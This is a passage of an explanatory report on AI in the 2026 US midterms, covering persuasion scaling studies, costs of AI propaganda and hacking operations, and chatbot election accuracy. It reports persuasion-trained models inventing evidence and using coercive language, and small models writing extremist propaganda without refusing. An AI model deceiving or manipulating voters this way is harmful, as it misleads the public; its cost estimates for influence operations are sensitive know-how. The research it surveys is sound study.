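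The second Trump administration cut about 1,000 employees from CISA, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026). That was about a third of the agency's staff, by the Brennan Center's figures. Several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that CISA's penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in, were not available before the midterms. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private testing instead, which a small county can't easily do.

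Some help returned late. In July 2026, Homeland Security announced that CISA's resources would again be available, and Arizona responded with a report titled *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026). CISA offered states security assessments on request during a call in August, according to PBS's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*. But by September, Homeland Security had still not restored funding for the center through which election offices shared threat warnings, even though Congress had directed it to. Padilla and Morelle (2026), two senior Democrats on election matters, complained about this in a letter.

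West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, did not feel abandoned by CISA. He said some of its help had never stopped, including free checks of his office's public websites. He had also hired one of the agency's departing election advisers, which not every state could do.

On Election Day in 2024, CISA ran a war room to exchange information with state and local officials. In 2026 the agency was expected to be largely absent, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The calm of November 2026 is a little less reassuring because fewer people were looking for intrusions. Hand counts and audits don't depend on CISA, so its retreat matters much more for registration databases and websites, where AI also helps attackers most.

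Rebuilding trust between CISA and the states may take longer than rebuilding CISA's staff. Collins (2026) reports that Trump officials asked the agency to secretly hack a voting machine and not to disclose any vulnerabilities it found. Attackers could still find and exploit a flaw that CISA kept secret, and AI is making such flaws easier to find.

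## Does a model trained with more computing power persuade better?

Some people expect influence over elections to go to whoever has the most computing power. The strongest version of this argument has three strands:

1. More training compute makes a better persuader, so the side with the best model wins over more voters per conversation.
2. More inference compute runs more persuaders, so the side that can pay for a million conversations beats the side that can pay for a thousand.
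3. Owning the compute gives a company control of the chatbots that people already consult, so it can influence voters without having to find an audience.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* describes a common fear that growing computing resources will make models increasingly persuasive and concentrate influence in a few hands. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) write in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that access to the most powerful AI could come to decide many contests of persuasion that now depend on motivation, reasoning and rhetorical skill. They add that even if both sides had equal access, the company supplying the model could give one side an advantage by choosing which positions the model will argue for.

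In practice the strands overlap, because a handful of companies train the largest models, own much of the hardware and run the most popular chatbots. Still, each could be true without the others. If small models persuaded as well as large ones, extra training compute would do little to help a campaign, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would have just as much power over what those users read.

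### Single messages

There is good reason to expect more training compute to make a model more persuasive. Language models get better at many tasks in a regular way as developers make them larger and train them on more text, a pattern called a scaling law. Persuasion might follow a scaling law too, but testing this takes thousands of human participants, because a computer can't check whether somebody has changed their mind.

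Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, ran an early large test. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, then measured the opinions of 25,982 US adults, most of whom had first read a message. The smallest model had 70 million parameters. The largest were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whose developers keep their sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. They gave all the open-weight models the same post-training so that differences in it wouldn't distort the comparison.

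A message from a model of average size (about 38 billion parameters) moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Persuasiveness rose by 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in model size (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of size).

With a logarithmic return, every tenfold increase in model size produces the same gain in persuasion. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and so does going from 100 billion to 1 trillion, although the first step takes 9 billion extra parameters and the second takes 900 billion. Each additional point of persuasion therefore requires far more parameters than the one before it.

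Even this curve probably overstates the advantage of large models. It predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters would be 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion, but Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a Chinese open-weight model with 7 billion. In the journal version of the study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried several other curves and found that one that flattens out fitted somewhat better. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only 1.25 points more.

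The curve may flatten because the small models' main problem was that some of their messages were garbled, off topic or on the wrong side of the issue. Once the researchers adjusted for these failures, they could no longer detect an advantage for larger models. The best models already had perfect scores for writing clearly and staying on topic. The journal version presents this only as a possible explanation, because the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

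*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier experiments and also found no significant difference in persuasiveness between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 families and Anthropic's Claude 3 family. But it had only three to five studies of each family, so it could easily have missed a difference.

A message of about 200 words also leaves little room for a large model's abilities to make a difference. Size might matter more in a conversation, where the model has to answer unexpected objections and come up with relevant facts.

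### Conversations

The UK experiments with nearly 77,000 people tested chatbots in conversation, and they measured scale by training compute instead of parameters. The largest model, Grok 3, had used roughly 64,000 times as much as the smallest. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much persuasiveness rose with each tenfold increase:

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in training compute | 95% interval |
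|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open-weight models given identical post-training | 1.83pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own versions | 0.32pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Training a model with more compute seems to make it more persuasive. The clearest evidence comes from the open-weight models, because their gain can't be due to differences in post-training.

The researchers found no reliable trend among the versions that developers post-trained themselves. Scale may still matter for the best models, since the interval includes 1.59 as well as zero. But the trend was significantly weaker than among the open-weight models, presumably because post-training differs between companies and affects persuasiveness more than size does.

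The overall estimate gives a simple formula for the gain in percentage points:

gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(new training compute / old training compute)

The leading models of early 2025 moved opinion by about 10.6 points. A model trained with 10 times as much compute should move it by about 12.2 points, and one trained with 100 times as much by about 13.8.

If two campaigns used chatbots on similar voters and one campaign's model had been trained with ten times the compute, that model's conversations would be about 15% more effective (12.2 against 10.6). The other campaign could make up the difference by holding about 15% more conversations. That is a real disadvantage, but much smaller than the gap in training costs would suggest.

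These predictions extend a trend beyond the models that anyone had tested. A model trained with 100 times the compute might be able to persuade people in ways that smaller models can't, and the trend among older models doesn't rule that out. The gains might also stop, if there is a limit to how much a single conversation can change people's views.

### Post-training can matter more than size

The developers' own versions included two releases of GPT-4o. The estimates of training compute below come from the research organization Epoch AI. The estimate for GPT-4.5 also relies on industry insiders.

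| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.76pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.51pp |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.05pp |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.62pp |

Grok 3 was trained with about 12 times as much compute as the newer version of GPT-4o but was less persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size and differed only in their post-training, yet their persuasiveness differed by 3.5 points in a head-to-head comparison. By the formula, a developer would need about 160 times the training compute to get a 3.5-point improvement from scale alone.

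Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. The newer version also made more false claims, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI probably wasn't trying to make the model more politically persuasive, which suggests that a company can change how persuasive its chatbot is without meaning to, and perhaps without noticing.

### Choosing the best of 12 replies

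The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. Training two open-weight models on about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations made no significant difference. A method that selects among possible replies worked much better:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o, and recorded how far each person's opinion had moved.
2. They used these to train a copy of GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. A model that scores another model's output in this way is called a reward model.
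3. In each new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies every time it was its turn to write.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

If the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical draft. With 20 drafts this rises only to about 1.9, so extra drafts soon add little. The gain also depends on how much the drafts differ. This may be why selection added 2.3 points to the open-weight models but only about 0.6 to the developers' own versions, whose answers tend to vary less.

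Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to raise the effect of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much compute.

Kobi Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small, widely available models can be tuned to persuade as well as massive proprietary ones. This is partly right, but the small model relied on a reward model to choose its replies. That reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's systems and which OpenAI could withdraw. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI would need an open-weight model to score the replies, and that might work less well. The small model also matched only the older GPT-4o, and the March 2025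 version was already considerably more persuasive.

### Are the models of 2026 more persuasive?

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran experiments comparing human persuaders with GPT-4o and five models that the earlier UK experiments had not tested, again in text conversations. The humans included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament. In the first two studies, the AI models moved opinion by an average of 13.9 percentage points. The debaters moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had picked the issues and researched them in advance.

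The AI models' effect of 13.9 points is 3.3 points larger than the 10.6 measured in early 2025. That is about the increase the formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in training compute, but the match is probably a coincidence. In the newer experiments, the models always had the instruction to supply facts, the conversations were longer, and there were only ten issues. Any of these differences could have raised the result.

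Comparing the newer experiments with one another is more informative, because the first three used the same issues and the same kind of instruction. Most conversations in the first two took place around November 2025, before Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out in 2026. The third experiment, in the spring of 2026, probably did use those models. Its AI effect was about 12.8 points, slightly lower than in the first two.

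So the newest models don't seem to have been noticeably more persuasive than their predecessors, although they were surely more capable in general. The comparison is rough, because the mix of developers probably changed too, and some developers' models persuade better than others. Chen and colleagues found Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least overall in both of their experiments. Still, the results fit the prediction of slow progress from scale better than the fear that persuasion would improve as quickly as mathematics or programming.

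The amount a model wrote made a clearer difference. AI replies averaged 294 words, and a conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited the models to writing roughly as much and as fast as a human debater, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. By the formula, cutting a model's training compute to a hundredth would reduce the effect by only 3.2 points.

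This helps anyone using a small model, because small models can write long replies quickly too. Among the open-weight models with identical post-training in the earlier UK experiments, the smaller ones were less accurate. But participants in the newer experiments were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false, so greater accuracy may not make a large model much more persuasive.

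Most of the AI effect also wore off. It had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. If the 1.59-point gain from ten times the training compute faded at the same rate, it would shrink to about 0.2 points.

### Does the ability to persuade concentrate or spread?

Training compute gives a large actor a modest advantage in persuasion, and most political actors can get much of it for free from open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about as much training compute as GPT-4o. So the important gap is between the best private model and the best one available to the public, and the difference between two campaigns' budgets matters much less. (Hacking may be different, because finding software flaws seems to depend more on having the most capable model.)

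The experiment with the debaters supports the same conclusion. Rich campaigns have always been able to hire better advocates, but a small charity or local activist can now use an ordinary commercial chatbot that persuades better in text than champion debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) think this could help such groups compete with better-funded rivals. It could also help a small propaganda operation, if the operation can get the model to write its propaganda. In the earlier study, the researchers warned that actors with little computing power could turn small open-weight models into strong persuaders and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

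The small actor may lack data. To build a reward model like the one in the UK experiments, it would need tens of thousands of conversations and a record of whether each person's opinion changed. At $2.39 each, the lowest price per conversation that Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated, 56,283 conversations would cost about $135,000. A government or a national party could easily afford that, but the lone consultant behind the fake Biden call probably couldn't.

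Such data is also hard to get from researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) released only 24 example conversations, partly because transcripts labeled with their effect on people's opinions could be used to train persuasive models. A company with a popular chatbot could get the data much more easily. It already has an enormous number of conversations, and would only have to ask its users what they think or infer it from what they write.

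In their UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore warn that powerful actors with privileged access to post-training techniques could gain a substantial advantage. This seems a stronger reason than training compute to expect persuasive power to be concentrated in a few hands. A company that knows what works on people could persuade better than rivals with equally large models.

That advantage would shrink if developers could train persuaders without human data, and some are trying. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) reports that even small models became significantly more persuasive after practicing in artificial settings. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters acted as prosecutors in historical London trials. Another language model played the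 juror and reported how likely it was to convict. One stubborn juror started at 10%. Before training, the larger prosecutor raised that probability by an average of 37 percentage points. After training, the average increase was 86 points, out of a possible 90.

The training also led the prosecutors to make up more evidence, from about one invented claim per case to more than six. They used more coercive language too, such as urging the juror to "update your belief", which is unlikely to work on a real voter.

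*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 835 people in which further training made an 8-billion-parameter model's texts more persuasive. But nobody seems to have shown that a model trained only on simulated listeners gets much better at persuading real ones. If such training works, a small group could build a strong persuader without a large company's data. Otherwise, the companies with the most users will keep an advantage that others can't overcome by renting more hardware.

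## How much computing power does a large operation need?

A rough calculation suggests that small actors can afford the computing power a large operation needs. If so, the second part of the argument, that whoever can run more AI gains more influence, does not hold.

### The cost of a million conversations

The calculation uses the earlier rule of thumb for running a model, counting both the tokens it reads and those it writes:

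FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters would need about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for one conversation with a voter, and about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a million. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small Llama of this size about as persuasive as an older GPT-4o. The estimate assumes that each conversation uses 12,000 tokens. About 3,000 of them are the chatbot's replies, enough for seven replies of 300 words. The rest are its instructions, the voter's messages and the earlier conversation, which the model may process again before each reply.

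Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, can in theory do nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Few users reach that speed, so this estimate uses 3 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, a million conversations would take one chip about a week. At $3 an hour, roughly the 2025 rental price, that would cost about $530.

| A million conversations with | FLOP | Time on one chip | Rent at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 7 days | $530 |
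| 8 billion, choosing the best of 12 replies | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 8 weeks | $4,000 |
| 35 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | 32 days | $2,300 |
| 405 billion parameters | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 1 year | $27,000 |

The best-of-12 row assumes that the chatbot drafts every reply 12 times and that a second model of the same size reads and scores all the drafts. The 405-billion-parameter model wouldn't fit in one chip's memory, so an operator would have to rent several chips for a shorter time. Many large models need less computing power than their size suggests because they use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, notes that some open-weight models have around a trillion parameters but use only 12 to 35 billion of them for each token.

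The speed is the least certain assumption. A chip has to read the model from memory for every token it generates, so it reaches a high speed only by handling many conversations at once. An operator who did this badly might get a tenth of the assumed speed and pay $5,300 for the million conversations. Chip rents can change too, but if they also rose tenfold, the cost would still be only about 5 cents per conversation.

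Video takes much more computing. If a video model with 14 billion parameters splits a five-second clip into 75,000 small patches and processes them all 100 times, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, as much as 1,100 conversations. The true figure is probably a few times higher because the model also compares the patches with one another. A 30-second ad might therefore take one chip several hours. But unlike a conversation, which reaches only one voter, the same ad can be shown to a million people.

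These sums are tiny compared with the cost of finding voters. In the earlier example of a 1-point race, getting voters to start the 2.1 million conversations would cost $5 million to $8 million, while running the small model for them would cost about $1,100. Even with the commercial model that Chen and colleagues (2025) used, computing made up only $0.05 of the $3.68 cost of a conversation.

### How much AI saves on writers

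AI was already much cheaper than human propagandists in 2023. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) used job ads and news reports about Russian troll farms to estimate that a post written by a person cost 44 cents on average, based on wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. OpenAI charged about a quarter of a cent for GPT-4 to write a post of the same length.

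Musser thought that most operators would still have a person check the model's drafts. This is cheaper than writing by hand if:

(cost of checking a draft + cost of generating it) / share of drafts that are usable < cost of writing a post

Suppose people check drafts six times as fast as they write posts. Checking a draft then costs about 7 cents, and generating it costs about 1 cent. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, each published post costs 11 cents, compared with 44 cents for one written by a person, which saves about $3.3 million over 10 million posts. Musser averaged over a wide range of wages and speeds and estimated savings of about $3 million, with an uncertainty range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. On average, the break-even point was one usable draft in four.

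Most of the 11 cents pays for a person to check the model's output, so cheaper computing would save an operator very little, but a model good enough to work unchecked would save a lot. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the saving is probably larger now, although people still approved much of the output in several operations that AI companies have exposed.

Musser also considered whether a government should train its own propaganda model. If the government could adapt an open-weight model for $600, spending $4.6 million on training a somewhat better model would pay off only after about 410 million posts. Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government posts about 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write them, so no single office would post enough to recover the cost. An 8-billion-parameter model could generate that many 40-token posts in about 11 days on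 one chip, not counting the time to process its instructions.

Propagandists don't always choose the cheapest method. Musser points out that deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology was developed, and suggests that ease of use matters more to propagandists than capability. This may be why so many operators kept using ChatGPT when they could have run an open-weight model that nobody could take away.

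### Propaganda from an ordinary computer

A model that is cheap to run is of little use if it keeps refusing requests or drops its assumed identity. Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, tested for both problems in four small models running on what he calls commodity hardware. Three were open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters, and the fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into Chrome.

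He gave the models eight personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic commenter on the far right. In each persona, each model replied to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. In each discussion, it answered the original post and a comment that had changed the poster's mind. This produced 11,520 replies and no refusals.

A language model then scored the replies from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the persona's style, tone and politics. The four models averaged between 3.9 and 4.4, and the choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. With every model, at least 94% of the aggressive far-right persona's replies to comments were extreme. For a calmer far-right persona, the share ranged from 37% to 67%, depending on the model.

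Olejnik concludes that fully automated propaganda is within reach of small groups and individuals. His experiment supports this for writing the propaganda, but no human rated the replies, and he did not measure whether they persuaded anyone. The scores are also doubtful. In one published example, the AI judge gave full marks for far-right politics to a sarcastic reply about whether the chicken or the egg came first. The judge's explanation quotes insults that don't appear in the printed reply, so either the paper shows the wrong reply or the judge made them up.

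In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) imagines a local candidate whose chatbot argues with voters on social media, and says the whole operation could run on a single laptop. His claim holds for a local race if the laptop writes 50 tokens a second. At that speed, it can produce the replies for about 1,400 conversations a day, so the 2,500 conversations in the earlier small-town example would take under two days. The 2.1 million conversations in the larger race would take about four years, so that attacker would need to rent one or two more powerful chips.

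Olejnik expects everyone involved in elections to use such tools soon, which would make access to them roughly equal. If so, running more AI would give a campaign little advantage over its rivals, because they could all afford to run as many conversations as they can find voters for.

### Swarms of AI accounts

Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms of AI accounts that keep their identities and coordinate with one another. Such a swarm needs computing power around the clock because its accounts have to read as well as write. If 10,000 accounts each process 50,000 tokens a day, running them on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, or a third of what one chip can do. With 35 billion parameters in use, it takes between one and two chips.

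A swarm could shift opinion even if no single message is persuasive, because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. If hundreds of apparently unrelated accounts in different communities express the same opinion and like one another's posts, a fringe view can look like common sense. Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms also damage the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's combined judgment to beat an expert's, because that tendency holds only if people judge independently.

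They also describe how a swarm could harass a politician or journalist until the target withdraws from public life, while the abuse looks like spontaneous anger. A swarm could also spread doubts about election commissions and courts until many people accept postponing a vote or rejecting a certified result. All of this is conditional, and they expect the harm to be greatest on platforms that reward engagement and do little to check where content comes from.

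One criticism of the paper is that it has no data of its own on swarms. Olejnik's 2025 paper describes the work as a conceptual risk model without an architecture or measurements. Simon and Altay's point about attention also applies, because a thousand fake accounts that talk mostly to one another don't make anything look popular to real voters.

The prediction that swarms will improve themselves by running millions of small tests also seems overstated, because a test needs an audience. Suppose readers share one version of a post 1% of the time and another 1.2% of the time. Detecting that difference reliably would take over 40,000 views of each version, so testing a million versions would take more than 40 billion views. The typical tweet from the Iranian operation STORM-2035 got 150 to 350 views. More efficient testing methods would need fewer views, but a swarm with a small audience would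 still collect little data, however much computing power it had.

### A simulated campaign

A later paper, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), simulates such campaigns on an artificial social network where language models play both the propagandists and the public. Each main run had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 accounts working for the campaign, and an AI manager gave those accounts private instructions. A matching run left out the campaign, so that the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway. They repeated each comparison 13 times.

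| Aim of the campaign | Shift on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|
| Raise support for eating insects | 0.13 |
| Raise trust in Russia | 0.13 |
| Lower trust in public institutions | 0.34 |

All three shifts were statistically significant, but Olejnik and colleagues stress that they are not estimates of what would happen to real people. When a civilian saw a post, another model scored how persuasive it was. A formula then moved the civilian's opinion by an amount that depended on this score, the civilian's trust in the source and a rate the researchers had set. The results show that the simulation works as designed, but the size of the shifts depends heavily on assumptions such as this rate.

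The simulated campaign also had a very high proportion of operator accounts, with one for every ten civilians. About half of the civilians interacted with one of these accounts. In an electorate of 5 million, the same ratio would require 500,000 fake accounts.

The researchers ran the model, Gemma 4 31B, on servers with Nvidia's H200 data-center chips, and in one larger run they simulated 100,000 civilians. This hardware is a poor guide to what a real operation needs, because much of the work went into simulating the public and judging around half a million or more encounters with posts in each run. A real operation targets real people, so it doesn't need to simulate them.

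An operator could, however, use a simulation like this to test messages before posting them, replacing some of the real views that testing needs with extra computing. That would help only if simulated voters react like real ones, and Olejnik and colleagues say their simulation still needs checking against real observations.

### What stays scarce when text is cheap

Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its posts. Platforms can also remove accounts in bulk, as X did with a network of 200,000 mentioned in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). An operator can regenerate the lost posts in hours, but new accounts start with no followers or history.

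Schroeder and colleagues predict that if cheap AI-generated posts flood social media, readers and ranking algorithms will rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. This would make established accounts more valuable and make it even harder for unknown accounts to get noticed.

Paying for distribution only partly solves the problem of reaching voters. Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated that showing their $1 offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, if every person persuaded on the policy counts as a vote. One rented chip running a small model could handle all those conversations in just over a week. At the prices in their trial, the ads and payments would cost about $4 million. Recruiting every active American user of the survey website Prolific, about 110,000 people, would add only 5,500 votes.

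An open campaign can reach voters more easily because it can contact them under its own name. The campaigns that CBS News found using AI to text voters could start the conversation instead of waiting for someone to click on an ad. A covert operator who tried this would need phone numbers and a believable reason for writing.

Local knowledge is probably becoming less scarce. In 2023 Musser expected models to have trouble imitating how people in a small community talk, and newer models are surely better at this. But a model trained on old text may lack recent details, such as a councilor's falling-out with a pastor last month, and such details matter most in the local races where AI has the best chance of changing a result. The Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 still relied on local employees for most of its original content.

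Attention is the hardest of these to replace, and some operations now seem to treat it as the goal. Jackson and Hendrix write that Russian influence operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what people talk about. Patrick Warren, Darren Linvill and colleagues at Clemson University measured this by following made-up stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, from social media into Google searches. Attention is an easier goal than persuasion because a reader can look up a story without believing it. But someone still has to notice the story, and extra computing power does little to ensure that.

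### Hacking may reward bigger budgets

Extra computing power should help more with hacking than with persuasion, because a hacking agent can often try another way in after a failure, whereas a persuader can't retry with the same voter as if the first attempt had never happened. The target computer's response also shows the hacking agent at once whether an attempt worked.

In early 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested several models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, giving them different token budgets. Progress rose steadily with the logarithm of the budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off.

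A better model helped even more. With 10 million tokens, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Claude Mythos Preview later reached a 30% success rate. At that rate, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. On a guarded network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

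A run of 100 million tokens is equivalent to about 8,000 persuasive conversations. With a model that uses 35 billion parameters per token, one run would take a chip six to seven hours and cost about $20. One run against each of 10,000 American election offices would take 90 chips about a month and cost roughly $190,000. A government could easily afford that, but a lone activist probably couldn't, so computing power separates large attackers from small ones here, unlike in propaganda.

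The attacker would also need a model good enough to succeed. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, and developers may keep their strongest hacking models from the public, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos Preview. Someone with $190,000 to spend on chips may find it harder to get a good enough model than to pay for running it. Even with the model and the chips, the attacker could reach only systems connected to a network, and in most places the machines that count the votes are not.

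## Can the companies that own the most computing power sway elections through their chatbots?

A covert operation has to find willing readers, but hundreds of millions of people already choose to use ChatGPT and Gemini. A change to one of these models can reach all its users at once, including voters who would skip a political ad. The third part of the argument about computing power depends on this reach.

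Running a chatbot on this scale takes a lot of computing power. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to OpenAI figures cited in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026). If a model with 35 billion active parameters processes 2,000 tokens for each message, the earlier formula gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a week. That would keep about 14,000 H100 chips busy, and renting them would cost about $360 million a year. The real cost is probably much higher, because many conversations are longer and the company needs spare chips for busy hours. Few organizations can afford this, but almost anyone can rent the one chip that a propaganda operation needs.

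Owning a lot of chips doesn't by itself attract users. Elon Musk's company xAI owns an enormous number of them, but its chatbot Grok has far fewer users than ChatGPT. Anthropic runs much of Claude on hardware that belongs to Amazon and Google, so a company doesn't have to own all the chips its chatbot runs on. A company needs computing power to serve a mass audience, but people choose a chatbot because they find it useful.

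### How many voters ask a chatbot?

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The figure was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Older people are more likely to vote, so the share among voters may be a little below 8%.

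Of those who used chatbots this way, 76% looked up candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had heard elsewhere. About 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate.

Far more people see the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of adults saw them often or extremely often in August 2026, up from 45% a year earlier, counting searches on any subject. A survey by the political consultants' foundation found that about two in five voters had received election details from an AI search summary (*How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, Xinhua, 2026). Only 1% called AI their most credible source. Many of these readers never asked for an AI answer, and Google doesn't let them turn the summaries off.

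Records of real conversations also show modest, mostly practical political use. Zu analyzed 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them, under a broad definition that included help with government forms. Users asked for information or help with a document far more often than they stated an opinion. Bode and Groome report that Jonathan Nagler of New York University found a higher share, 5% to 18%, in data from Grok and ChatGPT, again with many more factual questions than requests for a judgment. People agreed to share these conversations or posted them themselves, so the collections may leave out more private political questions.

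If about 4% of ChatGPT's messages are political, answering those alone would take fewer than 600 of the 14,000 chips. Making the chatbot useful enough at everything else that people come back takes far more computing power.

A chatbot can influence people even when it answers a factual question, because it selects the facts. In the British persuasion experiments, supplying facts worked better than any other technique.

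### Wrong answers about how to vote

In early 2024, chatbots were unreliable sources of voting information. In a test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, experts judged nearly half of Claude's answers inaccurate, and more than 60% of those from Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral.

Chatbots have since improved a great deal. According to Bode and Groome, Kevin Greene of Princeton University found in 2026 that answers about when, where and how to vote, and who may vote, were mostly about 92% to 95% accurate. Accuracy was lower in Spanish.

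Other audits report much worse results, mainly because they measure different things. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, rated only 71% of English answers and 55% of Spanish ones accurate and complete. But they failed any answer that left out a step a voter needed, and they chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed. Only 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong, including two from Meta's chatbot that put Election Day on November 4. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a 90% failure rate on election questions, which also counts bias and poor choice of sources. Nearly 36% of those answers had a factual error.

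The largest audit covered seven AI products and 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in the audit's October sample were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline or skip a required step. Claude answered one in three voting questions incorrectly, and ChatGPT one in ten. Bot Mutiny reports in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

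In the Pew survey, 40% of those using chatbots for election information, or roughly 8.5 million adults, asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. If each asked one question and 5.9% got a misleading answer, that would be about 500,000 people. Many would have noticed the mistake or checked elsewhere, and the rest presumably included supporters of both parties. The errors seem to result from carelessness, and would favor one party only if they mostly affected the other party's voters. That could happen in some states if chatbots answer worse in Spanish than in English. In Gardner's audit, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

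### Campaigns that write for chatbots

Political groups are trying to influence chatbots' answers about candidates. American Bridge, a liberal group that researches Republican candidates, publishes its findings in a form that chatbots can easily search, according to NOTUS. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that other strategists put more material online in bullet points, which chatbots seem more likely to use. Two former analytics chiefs of Kamala Harris's campaign built a tool that tracks three chatbots' answers about candidates and the sources for those answers.

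None of these groups seems to have published evidence that its work changed a chatbot's answers, let alone anyone's vote. Six months before the midterms, most of the operatives NOTUS interviewed had barely started.

Gardner's data suggest that campaigns have limited control over what chatbots cite. Campaign websites made up 4.6% of nearly 1.6 million citations, while local and regional news outlets made up 17%. Social media had a slightly larger share than campaign sites until October, when the AI products sharply reduced their use of it. Campaign sites then got about two and a half times as many citations as all social platforms combined. A company's decision about which sources its chatbot uses can apparently have more effect than months of work by outsiders.

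### Propaganda written for machines

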